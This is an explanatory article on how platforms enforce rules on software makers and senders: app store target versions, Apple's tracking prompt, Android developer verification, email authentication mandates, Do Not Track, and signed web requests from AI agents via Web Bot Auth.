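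Lower prices don't give a program a reputation. In April 2026 a German maker of research software, posting on Microsoft's support forum as "it audiotranskription", complained that its installers had triggered warnings for more than four months. The company's old certificate had a full reputation, but the company had renewed with a new key and had too few customers to rebuild that reputation quickly. The 460-day limit will make such renewals more frequent. Microsoft's most reliable remedy is to publish through its Store, whose programs never trigger SmartScreen warnings, but developers must then accept the Store's rules. Outside the Store, a program written for a few dozen specialists may never reach hundreds of installs, especially if the warning deters some of them.

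## App store rules and developer verification on phones

A Windows developer who dislikes the Microsoft Store's rules can still offer a program for download and put up with the warnings. In most countries an iPhone developer can't do this, because ordinary users can install apps only from Apple's App Store. Android allows sideloading, which means installing an app directly, for example from a website. But most people use Google Play or the store that came with their phone.

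Phone platforms also have more ways to apply pressure than browsers do. A website's owner can change a page at any time without approval, but Apple and Google review each app and each update before publishing it. The operating system blocks the app from using the camera, contacts and location until the user agrees, and the platform company designs the request. If a developer breaks a rule, the company can refuse the next update, hide the app from new users or remove it from the store. Refusing updates works well because a developer who can't fix bugs or support new phones will gradually lose customers.

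### Google Play's minimum target version

Every Android app states a target version, the version of Android it was designed for. A newer phone runs the app under many of the older version's rules so that it doesn't break, but this also let developers avoid new restrictions. Since Android 6 came out in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions one at a time while running. XDA Developers explains that an app targeting an older version still got its permissions at installation. NowSecure's *How Google aims to reduce mobile OS fragmentation with Android API levels* (2018) adds that developers could choose a low target to avoid features that helped users but made work for developers.

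Suppose a flashlight app requests access to the user's contacts. If it targets Android 5, the user has to accept the whole list of permissions to install it, whereas if it targets Android 6, it has to request the contacts separately, and the user can refuse and still use the app. The old lists gave little protection. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to them during installation.

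Most apps avoided the new rules. *Target Fragmentation in Android Apps* (2016), by Patrick Mutchler and three co-authors, examined 1.2 million free apps collected up to December 2015. It found that 93% of current apps targeted an outdated version of Android, and that 79% already did on the day their developers uploaded them.

In December 2017, Google (2017) announced a minimum target for Google Play. Android Central's *Changes to Google Play Store will require apps to be optimized* gives the original dates as August 2018 for new apps and November 2018 for updates. The first minimum was Android 8, so an app that wanted to keep publishing updates had to ask for permissions individually. The minimum now rises every year. Google has applied these rules to phone apps since August 31, 2026:

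| Type of app | Minimum target | If the app falls short |
|---|---|---|
| New app or update | Android 16 | Google Play rejects it |
| Existing app that stays unchanged | Android 15 | New users can't get it on phones with a newer Android version than its target |

People who installed an old app earlier can still reinstall it, so the penalty mainly affects the developer's future business. Even a finished app needs regular work to stay available to everyone. An abandoned app slowly disappears from the store, much as an unmaintained website now loses visitors because of Chrome's prompt.

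The rule ensures that updated apps ask for permissions, but users can still agree to a request they don't understand. It also applies only to apps on Google Play. In 2019 Google reported that over 95% of the spyware it detected outside the store deliberately targeted versions older than Android 6 to avoid these requests. Android 14, released in 2023, blocks the installation of such apps from any ordinary source, which mostly closes this loophole on newer phones.

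### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which took effect in April 2021, restricts apps' access to a number called the Identifier for Advertisers. If a shoe store's app and a game both send this number to an advertising company, the company can tell that both apps are on the same phone, and the game can show advertisements for shoes the user looked at. Under ATT, an app must show a prompt asking permission before it tracks the user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user chooses "Ask App Not to Track", iOS withholds the identifier. Apple's rules also ban other methods of tracking after a refusal, but those methods are harder to detect.

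European law already required apps to get consent for tracking, but *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) notes that many had ignored this requirement. *A Fait Accompli?* (2021) studied a representative sample of Android apps and found that most let outside companies track users, but few obtained consent first. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and found limited change in the presence of tracking. A developer who ignored the law faced a small chance of a fine, while an iPhone app that ignored ATT got no identifier.

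Early estimates of how many people agreed to tracking varied widely. The analytics company Flurry put the rate at around 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide in the first weeks, while AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, reported at least 41%. The companies looked at different apps, and the rate also depends on who is counted. If an app with 1,000 users shows the prompt to 500 of them and 150 agree, the consent rate is 30% of the people asked, but the app can track only 15% of its users.

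*Goodbye Tracking?* compared two versions of 1,759 apps from the British App Store, one from before ATT and one updated to comply with it. ATT did prevent apps from collecting the identifier without consent, but the average number of tracking components per app stayed roughly the same, and many apps still collected details about the phone that can help recognize it. Some apps broke Apple's rules by using a shared substitute identifier calculated from such details. Apple's definition of tracking left out what a company learns from its own services, which favored companies with many users, including Apple.

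Some evidence suggests that people were better off after Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT). In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel and colleagues compared American ZIP codes with different shares of iPhone users before and after the change. A 10% higher share was associated with about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud after ATT. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between neighborhoods, but not for anything else that began to affect iPhone users differently at the same time.

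The cost to advertisers is clearer. In February 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that the iOS changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta had campaigned against App Tracking Transparency (ATT) and had reason to emphasize the damage, but it was also reporting bad news to its own investors. Small businesses suffered too when they could no longer tell which advertisements brought in customers.

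European competition authorities accepted that Apple could protect privacy but objected to how it did so. France's authority had refused to suspend App Tracking Transparency before its launch, but in March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for how it had implemented the system between 2021 and 2023. Apple's prompt did not meet all the legal requirements for consent, so publishers had to show a second one, and users had to agree to tracking twice even though they could refuse it once. The French privacy regulator had advised that small changes would have made one prompt sufficient, so the authority considered the second one unnecessary. It also found that the arrangement hurt small publishers most, because they had little data of their own to use instead.

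Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request. In Germany, Apple offered to make the prompts for its own services and other companies' apps more alike, and to simplify the process for developers. Apple has defended ATT against the criticism, saying it gives users a clear choice and applies to all developers, including Apple. In October 2025 it warned that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe, in which case users would lose a protection because of a dispute about how many times apps should ask.

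### Google's identity check for Android developers

Google had required developers on Google Play to verify their identity since 2023. On August 25, 2025, it announced that it would extend the requirement to apps from every other source. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) compared the plan to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app. The aim was to stop criminals from returning under a new name after Google removed a harmful app.

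The rule covers certified Android devices, which come with Google's services. By a count from F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). The check works as follows:

1. The developer proves its identity to Google. An individual provides a government ID, and an organization also needs a business number that is free but can take up to 28 days to get.
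2. The developer registers each app's package name, a unique technical name, and proves possession of the private key that signs the app.
3. When someone installs the app, a system service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it.
4. A registered app installs normally. An unregistered one doesn't, unless the user has gone through a special procedure or installs it from a computer with adb, a tool for developers.

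Android apps had always carried signatures, but these showed only that an update came from the same source as the original app. With registration, Google also knows the developer's name.

Google's main example in *Android developer verification* is a telephone scam in Southeast Asia. A caller claims that the victim's bank account is in danger and that a "verification app" will protect it, then coaches the victim past Android's warnings. The app reads the bank's security codes from the victim's notifications, and the criminals empty the account. An ordinary warning is weak protection here because someone the victim trusts is explaining why to ignore it.

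### Protests and concessions

F-Droid warned in September 2025 that Google's developer verification rule could end alternative app stores (Android Authority, *Google's new rules could wipe out sideloading and alternative app stores*, 2025). Volunteers write many of the apps F-Droid distributes, and some don't want to give Google their names. The digital rights group EFF questioned why Google needed a driver's license to judge whether an app was safe, and feared that some developers would leave Android.

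In February 2026, EFF, F-Droid, the Tor Project and dozens of other organizations sent Google an open letter, which the software company Nextcloud (2026) published in full. The signatories objected that developers who had chosen not to use Google's store would still need its permission to reach users. They warned that Google could disable any app on almost every Android phone, and that governments might demand to see its database, which could endanger people who write apps for activists in repressive countries. They also expected Google to learn about competing products early. They argued that existing protections were sufficient, including warnings, limits on what apps can access, and Google's malware scanner, Play Protect.

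Google had replied in 2025 that sideloading was "not going away", and that verified developers could distribute their apps wherever they liked. But it also changed the plan considerably:

| | Plan in August 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First four countries | All apps on certified devices | Only apps from seven participating stores |
| Users who want an unregistered app | No special procedure for phones | A procedure with a one-day wait |
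| Students and hobbyists | A separate account, without details | A free account, with no ID, for up to 50 devices |
| Other countries | 2027 and beyond | Gradually from January 2027 |

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes the advanced flow, Google's procedure for allowing unregistered apps, which is designed to interrupt a scam. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, which ends any call or remote connection, and unlocks it again. After a day, the user confirms the choice with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Android still shows a warning before each installation, but the user can continue with one tap.

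The wait delays an enthusiast by one day, and only once, but it could be a much greater obstacle to a phone scammer who needs the victim to move money before talking to a relative or the bank. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents to an Android Authority poll called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers of a website for Android enthusiasts are unlikely to represent the people such scams target.

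A full account costs $25 for developers outside Google Play. Google says registering an app takes under ten minutes, and it lets app stores register apps for developers who authorize them to. Verification is harder for people who cannot or will not give their names. An anonymous developer can use the hobbyist account, but its 50-device limit is too low for an app with thousands of users. Those users would need the advanced flow, and Google's *Frequently asked questions* warns that unregistered apps already on a phone can't update without it or adb.

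US sanctions prevent Google from verifying developers in some countries, so Google doesn't check for verification on phones located in comprehensively sanctioned countries. Developers there can still reach users in their own country, but people elsewhere will have trouble installing their apps.

### The first four countries

The rule took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, on devices with Android 7 or newer. It applies to apps from Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, OPPO, Xiaomi, vivo and Transsion. In June, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reported that over 99% of Play developers' apps were already registered. Google had registered most of them automatically, using information it already had. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that by November, registered apps accounted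 for over 99% of Android installs worldwide.

These figures show that few users will notice the rule, but not that it reduces fraud. The scam in Google's example uses an app that the victim downloads directly, and the rule will not cover direct downloads until Google extends the check to all sources during 2027. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, quotes Google's plan to make this extension over several months, after starting worldwide with the same seven distributors. F-Droid is also outside the first phase. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reports that F-Droid has rewritten its app for a new version despite the threat.

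Criminals may also respond as they did to code signing, by using stolen identities or buying accounts from real developers. Verification would still help if these workarounds made each new attack slower or more expensive. To measure that, Google would have to publish how often banned developers return, and compare fraud losses before and after the rule covers direct downloads.

### How much app review keeps out

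Google justified developer verification with an analysis that found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than from Google Play. In its announcement, Google didn't explain how it counted the malware or whether it adjusted for the number of installs.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), an independent study by Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge, found a smaller difference between stores. It used a security company's records of 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019. Google Play accounted for 87% of installs but 67% of installs of unwanted apps, a category that includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware. Alternative stores accounted for 5.7% of installs and just over 10% of the unwanted ones, so an app from an alternative store was a little over twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Direct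 web downloads were rare but riskier still. The study used a broader definition of a bad app than Google did, so its results do not contradict Google's figure. They suggest that Google Play's checks help, but that most unwanted apps still arrived through Google Play because most people use it.

The platforms publish large totals of rejected apps. Google, for example, blocked 2.36 million from Google Play in 2024. These numbers don't show how many of the apps would have harmed anyone, or how many harmful ones got through.

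Some serious malware has still reached the official app stores. In 2015 criminals distributed an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, and developers who used it unknowingly put malicious code into their own products. According to internal Apple emails, about 128 million users had downloaded at least one of the more than 2,500 infected apps in the App Store. Verifying the developers' names would not have helped, since the developers were honest. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported malware in apps on both the App Store and Google Play that searched users' photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. People had downloaded the infected apps on Google Play more than 242,000 times.

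### Security and the stores' commissions

Apple and Google have traditionally taken up to 30% of what users pay inside apps, so critics suspect that rules presented as security measures also protect this income. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, challenged the rules in August 2020 by adding its own payment system to the game. Apple and Google removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued both.

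Apple argued that reviewing every app and banning other stores kept iPhones safer. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac, which allows notarized programs from elsewhere, had an unacceptable amount of malware. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, suspected that Federighi was exaggerating for the trial. In a message shown in evidence, the head of an Apple anti-fraud team had compared app review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. Even so, in 2021 the judge accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple to control installation, and Apple won on nine of ten claims. An appeals court agreed in 2023, partly because buyers could choose between Apple's closed system and Android's open one. That choice will mean less if Android becomes harder to use without Google's approval.

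Epic won its remaining claim, so Apple had to let apps tell users about other ways to pay. Apple then charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through links to outside websites and showed a full-screen warning before opening those links. The warning imitated a security measure, although the user was only leaving to pay somewhere else. In internal messages, an employee favored the words "external website" because they sounded scary and executives would love them. In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of court and banned the commission and that form of the warning. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but held that Apple could charge some fee.

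Google lost its case in December 2023, when a jury found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The jury had heard about payments and agreements that discouraged competing stores. The judge's 2024 order required Google to distribute rival stores through Google Play, which Google warned could endanger users. The order let Google take reasonable security measures, but Google would have to prove that they were strictly necessary if someone challenged them.

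The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to both companies since March 2024, sets a similar test. Apple must allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, but it may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures against software that endangers the phone. Apple scans and reviews apps from those stores before users can install them. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers told customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It also took the preliminary view that Apple's fees, its conditions for developers and the confusing installation steps discouraged the use of other stores. Apple replied that the Commission was making users less safe and forcing the company to give away its technology.

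Google's developer verification could face the same test in Europe, because the Act also covers Android. Google could argue that scammers get users past ordinary warnings and that the advanced flow leaves users a choice. Critics could ask why Google itself must hold developers' names when an independent organization could check identities, as certificate authorities do for websites.

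## Email sender rules, and why Do Not Track failed

Email has no equivalent of app review, so any server can offer a message to any address. The original system also let senders put any name in the "From" line, so a forged message could look just like a real one from a bank. Engineers developed three voluntary standards against forgery, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but DMARC spread slowly until Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use all three in 2024. Browser makers had meanwhile tried a voluntary signal called Do Not Track, which let users ask websites not to track them. Most websites ignored these requests, although every major browser came to support the signal.

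### One message through three checks

Suppose the invented bookshop heronbooks.example sends its newsletter to a reader's Gmail address. According to *Split Alignment* (Hamza, Jonker and colleagues, 2026), an email can carry three different domains. The envelope domain tells servers where to return undeliverable mail, the signer domain belongs to whoever signed the message, and the visible domain appears in the "From" line. Gmail's server checks them as follows:

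1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The newsletter's envelope domain is mail.heronbooks.example. Gmail looks up that name in the domain name directory and finds a list of network addresses that may send mail for it. The newsletter came from one of them, so it passes.
2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The bookshop's server has signed the message. Gmail fetches the public key from the directory records of the signer domain, heronbooks.example, and finds that the signature matches.
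3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** Gmail compares the domains that passed with the visible domain, heronbooks.example. By default, two names match if they belong to the same registered domain, and one match is enough.
4. **Policy.** If neither matches, Gmail looks up what the bookshop wants done with such mail. The policy can be "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (treat it as spam) or "reject".

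Suppose a swindler sends a message with heronbooks.example in the "From" line, but with swindler.example as the envelope and signer domain. The message passes SPF and DKIM, because the swindler controls swindler.example and can publish the right records for it. It fails DMARC, because swindler.example doesn't match the domain the reader sees. But if the bookshop's DMARC policy is "none", the forgery may still reach the inbox.

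Forged mail can also pass DMARC. A company might stop renting a cloud server but leave the server's address in the SPF record of a forgotten subdomain. An attacker who rents the same address can then send mail in the whole company's name. Hamza and colleagues found 528,000 vulnerable SPF records, which exposed about 79,000 organizations' domains to this kind of forgery.

### Why few domains used DMARC

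In 2017, 53.8% of popular domains with mail servers had an SPF record but only 5.4% had a DMARC record, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018).

Administrators had technical reasons to hesitate. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) describes students who forward their university mail to Gmail. The forwarded message arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the original sender's list of permitted servers, so the SPF check fails. Mailing lists have the same problem, and they often change the text of a message, which breaks the DKIM signature too. A domain owner with a strict policy could therefore lose legitimate mail.

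Publishing a policy also did little good if receiving servers ignored it. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 47 email providers, 37 of which had DMARC records for their own domains. But providers often failed to enforce the policies of other domains.

### From delay to rejection

In 2022, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication for all incoming mail, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. The same post announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, with Yahoo's support.

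A bulk sender is anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Mail from all of a domain's subdomains counts together, and a sender who reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists different penalties for different failures:

| Requirement for bulk senders | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|
| Pass both SPF and DKIM | Delay, rejection or the spam folder |
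| Visible domain matches the SPF or DKIM domain | Delay, rejection or the spam folder |
| Encrypted connection between mail servers | Delay, rejection or the spam folder |
| A DMARC record, with at least the policy "none" | No help from Google with delivery problems |
| One-click unsubscribe in marketing mail | No help from Google with delivery problems |
| No more than 0.3% of messages reported as spam | No help from Google with delivery problems |

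The penalty for a missing DMARC record may be heavier in practice, because Google's error codes include one for delaying such mail.

Google enforced the rules gradually. At first it returned a temporary error for some failing messages, which the sending server normally retries later. It then began rejecting a share of them, and in November 2025 it increased both temporary errors and rejections. Each error code identifies the failed check, so the sender's administrator knows what to fix.

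Microsoft moved faster. In *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025), published on April 2, 2025, it announced a similar rule for Outlook.com and its other consumer mail services, with the same threshold of 5,000 messages. Microsoft planned to start by sending failing mail to the junk folder, but on April 29, six days before the rule took effect, it decided to reject that mail instead. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft's explanation that rejection would "remove any confusion on why a message was in the junk folder". A rejected message comes back with a reason, while a sender may never learn that a message went to junk.

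Publishing the records takes little work, but a company first has to find every service that sends mail in its name, such as its payroll provider or newsletter software. The rules can also cause problems for recipients. Google exempts forwarded mail and mailing lists from the matching requirement, but a user commenting on Microsoft's announcement reported never receiving a message with a link needed to open tickets they had bought. The user's address of more than 20 years forwarded to Outlook.com. The user blamed the new rule, though nobody in the discussion had confirmed the cause.

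### More authentication, but weak policies

The amount of authenticated mail rose sharply. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, according to Google figures that Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites from Forbes. Yahoo reported a 70% increase in the use of authentication, according to Validity's *Yahoo's take on key email developments in 2024*. Valimail and Validity both sell email services and benefit from such rules, but the figures come from Google and Yahoo, which receive the mail and can count it.

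Public directory records also point to an effect. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million more domains with DMARC between February and mid-December 2024, more than twice the pace of 2023. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, likewise sees a step in the adoption curve after the 2024 rules. The rules only required the policy "none", however, and many owners went no further:

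| Scan | Domains with a DMARC record | Share of those that ask for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 55.6% of the top 100,000 | 47% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 458,467 of the top million | 46.9% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 58.1% of 99,300 top domains | 64.0% |

The last row comes from Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*. Its enforcement rate may be higher partly because Chenard uses a looser definition; Länge and colleagues also count a domain as unprotected if its policy leaves subdomains open to forgery. Adoption among top domains has nearly stopped growing. Länge and colleagues measured 58.4% in December 2025, slightly more than Chenard found on a similar list eight months later.

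Many owners seem to have copied the shortest record that satisfied the rule. Berezin found 58,064 domains with an identical record containing only the version number and the policy "none", and another 32,682 whose record differed by one semicolon. Together they make up a fifth of the domains with DMARC in that scan. Owners who use these records don't get the reports of failed checks that would help them prepare for a stricter policy.

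The United States government, by contrast, set a higher standard in 2017, when it ordered its federal civilian agencies to adopt DMARC with the policy "reject" within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months. The government could give orders to its own agencies, while Google was dealing with millions of domain owners it didn't control. Some of them would have lost legitimate mail under a strict policy, so it was reasonable for Google to start with "none". But Google has set no date for requiring more, so owners have little reason to move to a stricter policy.

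### Spam from senders who pass

A spammer can register a domain, publish correct records and pass all three checks, just as a phishing site can get a valid certificate. Google therefore also asks senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. If the bookshop sends 20,000 newsletters to Gmail users, 20 reports bring it to the lower limit and 60 to the upper one. Rates above 0.1% hurt delivery, and a bulk sender above 0.3% can't get help from Google until it has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Authentication makes these penalties fairer, because forgers can't as easily ruin the bookshop's record by sending spam in its name. But a spammer can abandon a domain with a bad record and buy another.

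Cloudflare, which also filters email, saw mixed results. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* compares Cloudflare's data for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The share of messages that passed DMARC rose from 87% to 89%, and the share classed as spam fell from 7.4% to 4.5%, but the share classed as malicious nearly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.7%. The data don't show how many malicious messages passed the checks, but wider authentication did not stop criminals from sending them.

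Even the pass rate is uncertain. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that 46% of 450 million emails in another Cloudflare analysis failed DMARC. The two samples presumably contain very different mail, so neither rate represents email as a whole.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was much simpler than email authentication. If a user turned it on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent to a website. The line meant that the user didn't want to be tracked, and the site was supposed to comply.

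Researchers proposed the Do Not Track signal in 2009, and Firefox adopted it in 2011. That year the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, formed a group to decide what a site had to do when it received the signal. The members never agreed on what counted as tracking. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's browsing, while much of the advertising industry was willing to stop showing targeted advertisements but wanted to keep collecting the data. Advertising trade groups nevertheless promised at a White House event in February 2012 to honor the signal.

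Three months later, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The W3C draft required the signal to reflect a user's own choice, and advertisers argued that a default setting would reflect Microsoft's choice instead. Microsoft replied that people would see the setting while installing Windows 8 and could change it. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft and a founder of the Apache web server project, added a rule to Apache's standard settings that discarded the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Apache later removed the rule, but a major advertising trade group told its members that they didn't have to honor Microsoft's default, and Yahoo said it would ignore the browser's signal.

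The default mattered because a site that honored the signal would lose more advertising income as more visitors sent it. A hypothetical news site earns two dollars per thousand page views with targeted advertisements and one dollar without. If 10% of its visitors send the signal, honoring it costs the site 5% of its advertising income. If half of them send it, the cost is 25%. The site loses nothing by ignoring the signal. Advertisers could accept the loss if few people turned the signal on, but not if a popular browser turned it on for all its users.

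The effort then slowly collapsed. The advertising trade group left the W3C talks in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honoring the signal from any browser in 2014. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015. The W3C group closed in January 2019 without finishing a standard, because adoption was too low. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because the extra line could help sites recognize a user, and Firefox removed it in 2025. A California law had required sites since 2014 to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

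Gmail can refuse to deliver mail from a sender who fails its checks. A browser that sent Do Not Track had no similar leverage, because it had already requested the page and would display it whether or not the site complied. It also couldn't check compliance, since a company could store and combine its records on its own servers, which the browser couldn't inspect. Blocking every site that ignored the signal would have hurt the browser's own users, who would have lost access to those sites.

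Browser makers did have some control over tracking tools, and they later used it. Firefox began blocking cookies from known tracking companies by default in 2019, and Safari blocked all cookies from outside companies in 2020. Like Apple's refusal to give apps the advertising identifier, the blocking worked without trackers' consent, although trackers could look for other ways to recognize people.

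### Global Privacy Control

A group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers introduced a successor to Do Not Track, called Global Privacy Control, in October 2020. It works in almost the same way, with the browser adding a short line to each request. But the new signal is narrower. It means that the user objects to the sale or sharing of personal data, and some state laws give people a right to object to this.

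California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat a Global Privacy Control signal as a valid opt-out request. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states also require businesses to honor such signals.

The law supplies the penalty that Do Not Track lacked, but regulators enforce it far less evenly than mail servers enforce sender rules. Gmail can test every message within moments, while a regulator has to choose a few companies, investigate them and prove what they did with the data. The right also covers only residents of certain states, and a company that honors the signal may still collect data for its own use.

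Colorado's rules also address the old dispute over defaults. A signal that is switched on by default in preinstalled software doesn't count as the user's choice, but choosing to install a browser marketed for its privacy protection can. From January 2027, California will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal, so users will no longer need a special browser or an extension to send one.

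## Signed web traffic from AI agents

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask bots, or automated visitors, to leave certain pages alone. Like Do Not Track, this is only a request. The main search engines generally follow it, but any bot can ignore it. Cloudflare now adds more detailed requests for customers who let it manage the file, for example that bots may index a page for search but not use it to train AI models. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that these entries express a preference and don't block anything.

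To enforce a rule against a particular bot, a site has to recognize it. Until recently, sites had two main clues to a bot's identity, and AI agents have made both less useful.

The User-Agent header is a line in each web request that names the program making it, but anyone can write "Googlebot" there. Agents also have an innocent reason to give another program's name. Many run a copy of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, and need sites to treat them as Chrome so that pages display properly. When Cloudflare proposed a new way to identify agents in May 2025, it noted that they often send Chrome's User-Agent.

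The other clue is the network address, which is harder to fake because the site sends its reply there. Some bot operators also publish lists of the addresses they use. But as Cloudflare points out, several services may share an address, and addresses change. An agent on a rented cloud server uses an address that belongs to the cloud company, which may give it to another customer next week. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

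Sites can't ignore the problem. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites reports that bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and that more than half of the traffic Cloudflare measures is automated.

### How Web Bot Auth works

In Cloudflare's method, Web Bot Auth, the bot's operator signs each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, sets out the current version.

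Suppose that an invented company runs a shopping assistant called Quill, and that a customer asks Quill whether heronbooks.example, the invented bookshop, has a certain book about herons. Web Bot Auth then works as follows:

1. **Key pair.** Quill's operator has generated a key pair in advance and keeps the private key on its servers.
2. **Directory.** It has published the public key in a small file, called a key directory, at a standard location on its own domain, quill.example.
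3. **Request.** Quill prepares a request for the book's page and adds a Signature-Agent header with the address quill.example.
4. **Signature.** Quill lists the parts of the request it is signing and an expiry time, signs them with the private key, and sends everything to the bookshop.
5. **Key lookup.** The bookshop reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches Quill's directory over HTTPS, unless it already has a recent copy.
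6. **Check.** It picks the right key from the directory, tests the signature, and confirms that it hasn't expired.
7. **Decision.** If everything matches, the bookshop applies whatever rule it has for Quill. It may allow the request, limit how many Quill can make, or refuse.

A company that handles traffic for the bookshop, such as Cloudflare, can do the checking instead. Quill's request might look like this, with the key's fingerprint and the signature shortened and the long line broken up:

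```
GET /books/herons HTTP/1.1
Host: heronbooks.example
Signature-Agent: quill="https://quill.example"
Signature-Input: quill=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="quill");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126700;
    keyid="k3Qm...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: quill=:Zx81...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GET, /books/herons and Host | Quill wants to read this page on the bookshop's site |
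| Signature-Agent | Quill's key directory is on this domain |
| The list in parentheses | The signature covers the method (GET), the site's name, the page's path and Quill's address |
| created and expires | Quill signed at noon UTC on December 1, 2026, and the signature lasts five minutes |
| keyid | The fingerprint of the public key to use |
| tag | This is a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | The signature itself |

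An agent can sign as little as the site's name, the Signature-Agent address and the signature's details, such as its dates. Anyone who stole such a signature could reuse it for any page on the bookshop's site until it expired, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. With the request above, a thief could only fetch the same page again within five minutes. The signature doesn't cover what an agent enters in an order form unless the agent adds a hash of the contents and signs that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only read pages.

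The site must also look up the address and key as a pair. Otherwise, an attacker could sign with its own key but put Quill's address in the header. If the bookshop knew the attacker's key from an earlier visit and checked only the key, it would attribute the request to Quill.

If someone steals Quill's private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Sites that have saved a copy will still accept signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh that copy, which can take up to a day with the draft's sample directory.

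Compliance costs little because the operator needs only a domain, a key pair, a small file and some computing time for each signature. Together these cost far less than a block of network addresses.

### An unfinished standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published ACME, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth on October 23, 2025. The group met less than two weeks later, and several participants questioned what problem it was meant to solve. Minutes from the IETF (2025) show that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals to discuss that question instead. One chair, David Schinazi, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun".

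The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, called for a specification to be ready for the IETF's steering group in April 2026. But the working group didn't adopt Meunier and Major's text as a draft until September 1, 2026, according to the history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Companies are therefore using a protocol whose details can still change. The format of the Signature-Agent header has already changed, and some bots still send the old one.

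### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at quill.example signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. A site that knows which company owns a domain can infer that the company's agent sent the request. The site learns much less from an unfamiliar domain, since a scammer can register one and later abandon it, as spammers do.

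The signature is still useful for dealing with honest operators. The bookshop can count Quill's requests, complain to its operator, or block it without blocking other customers of the same cloud company. Impostors also can't ruin Quill's reputation by using its name.

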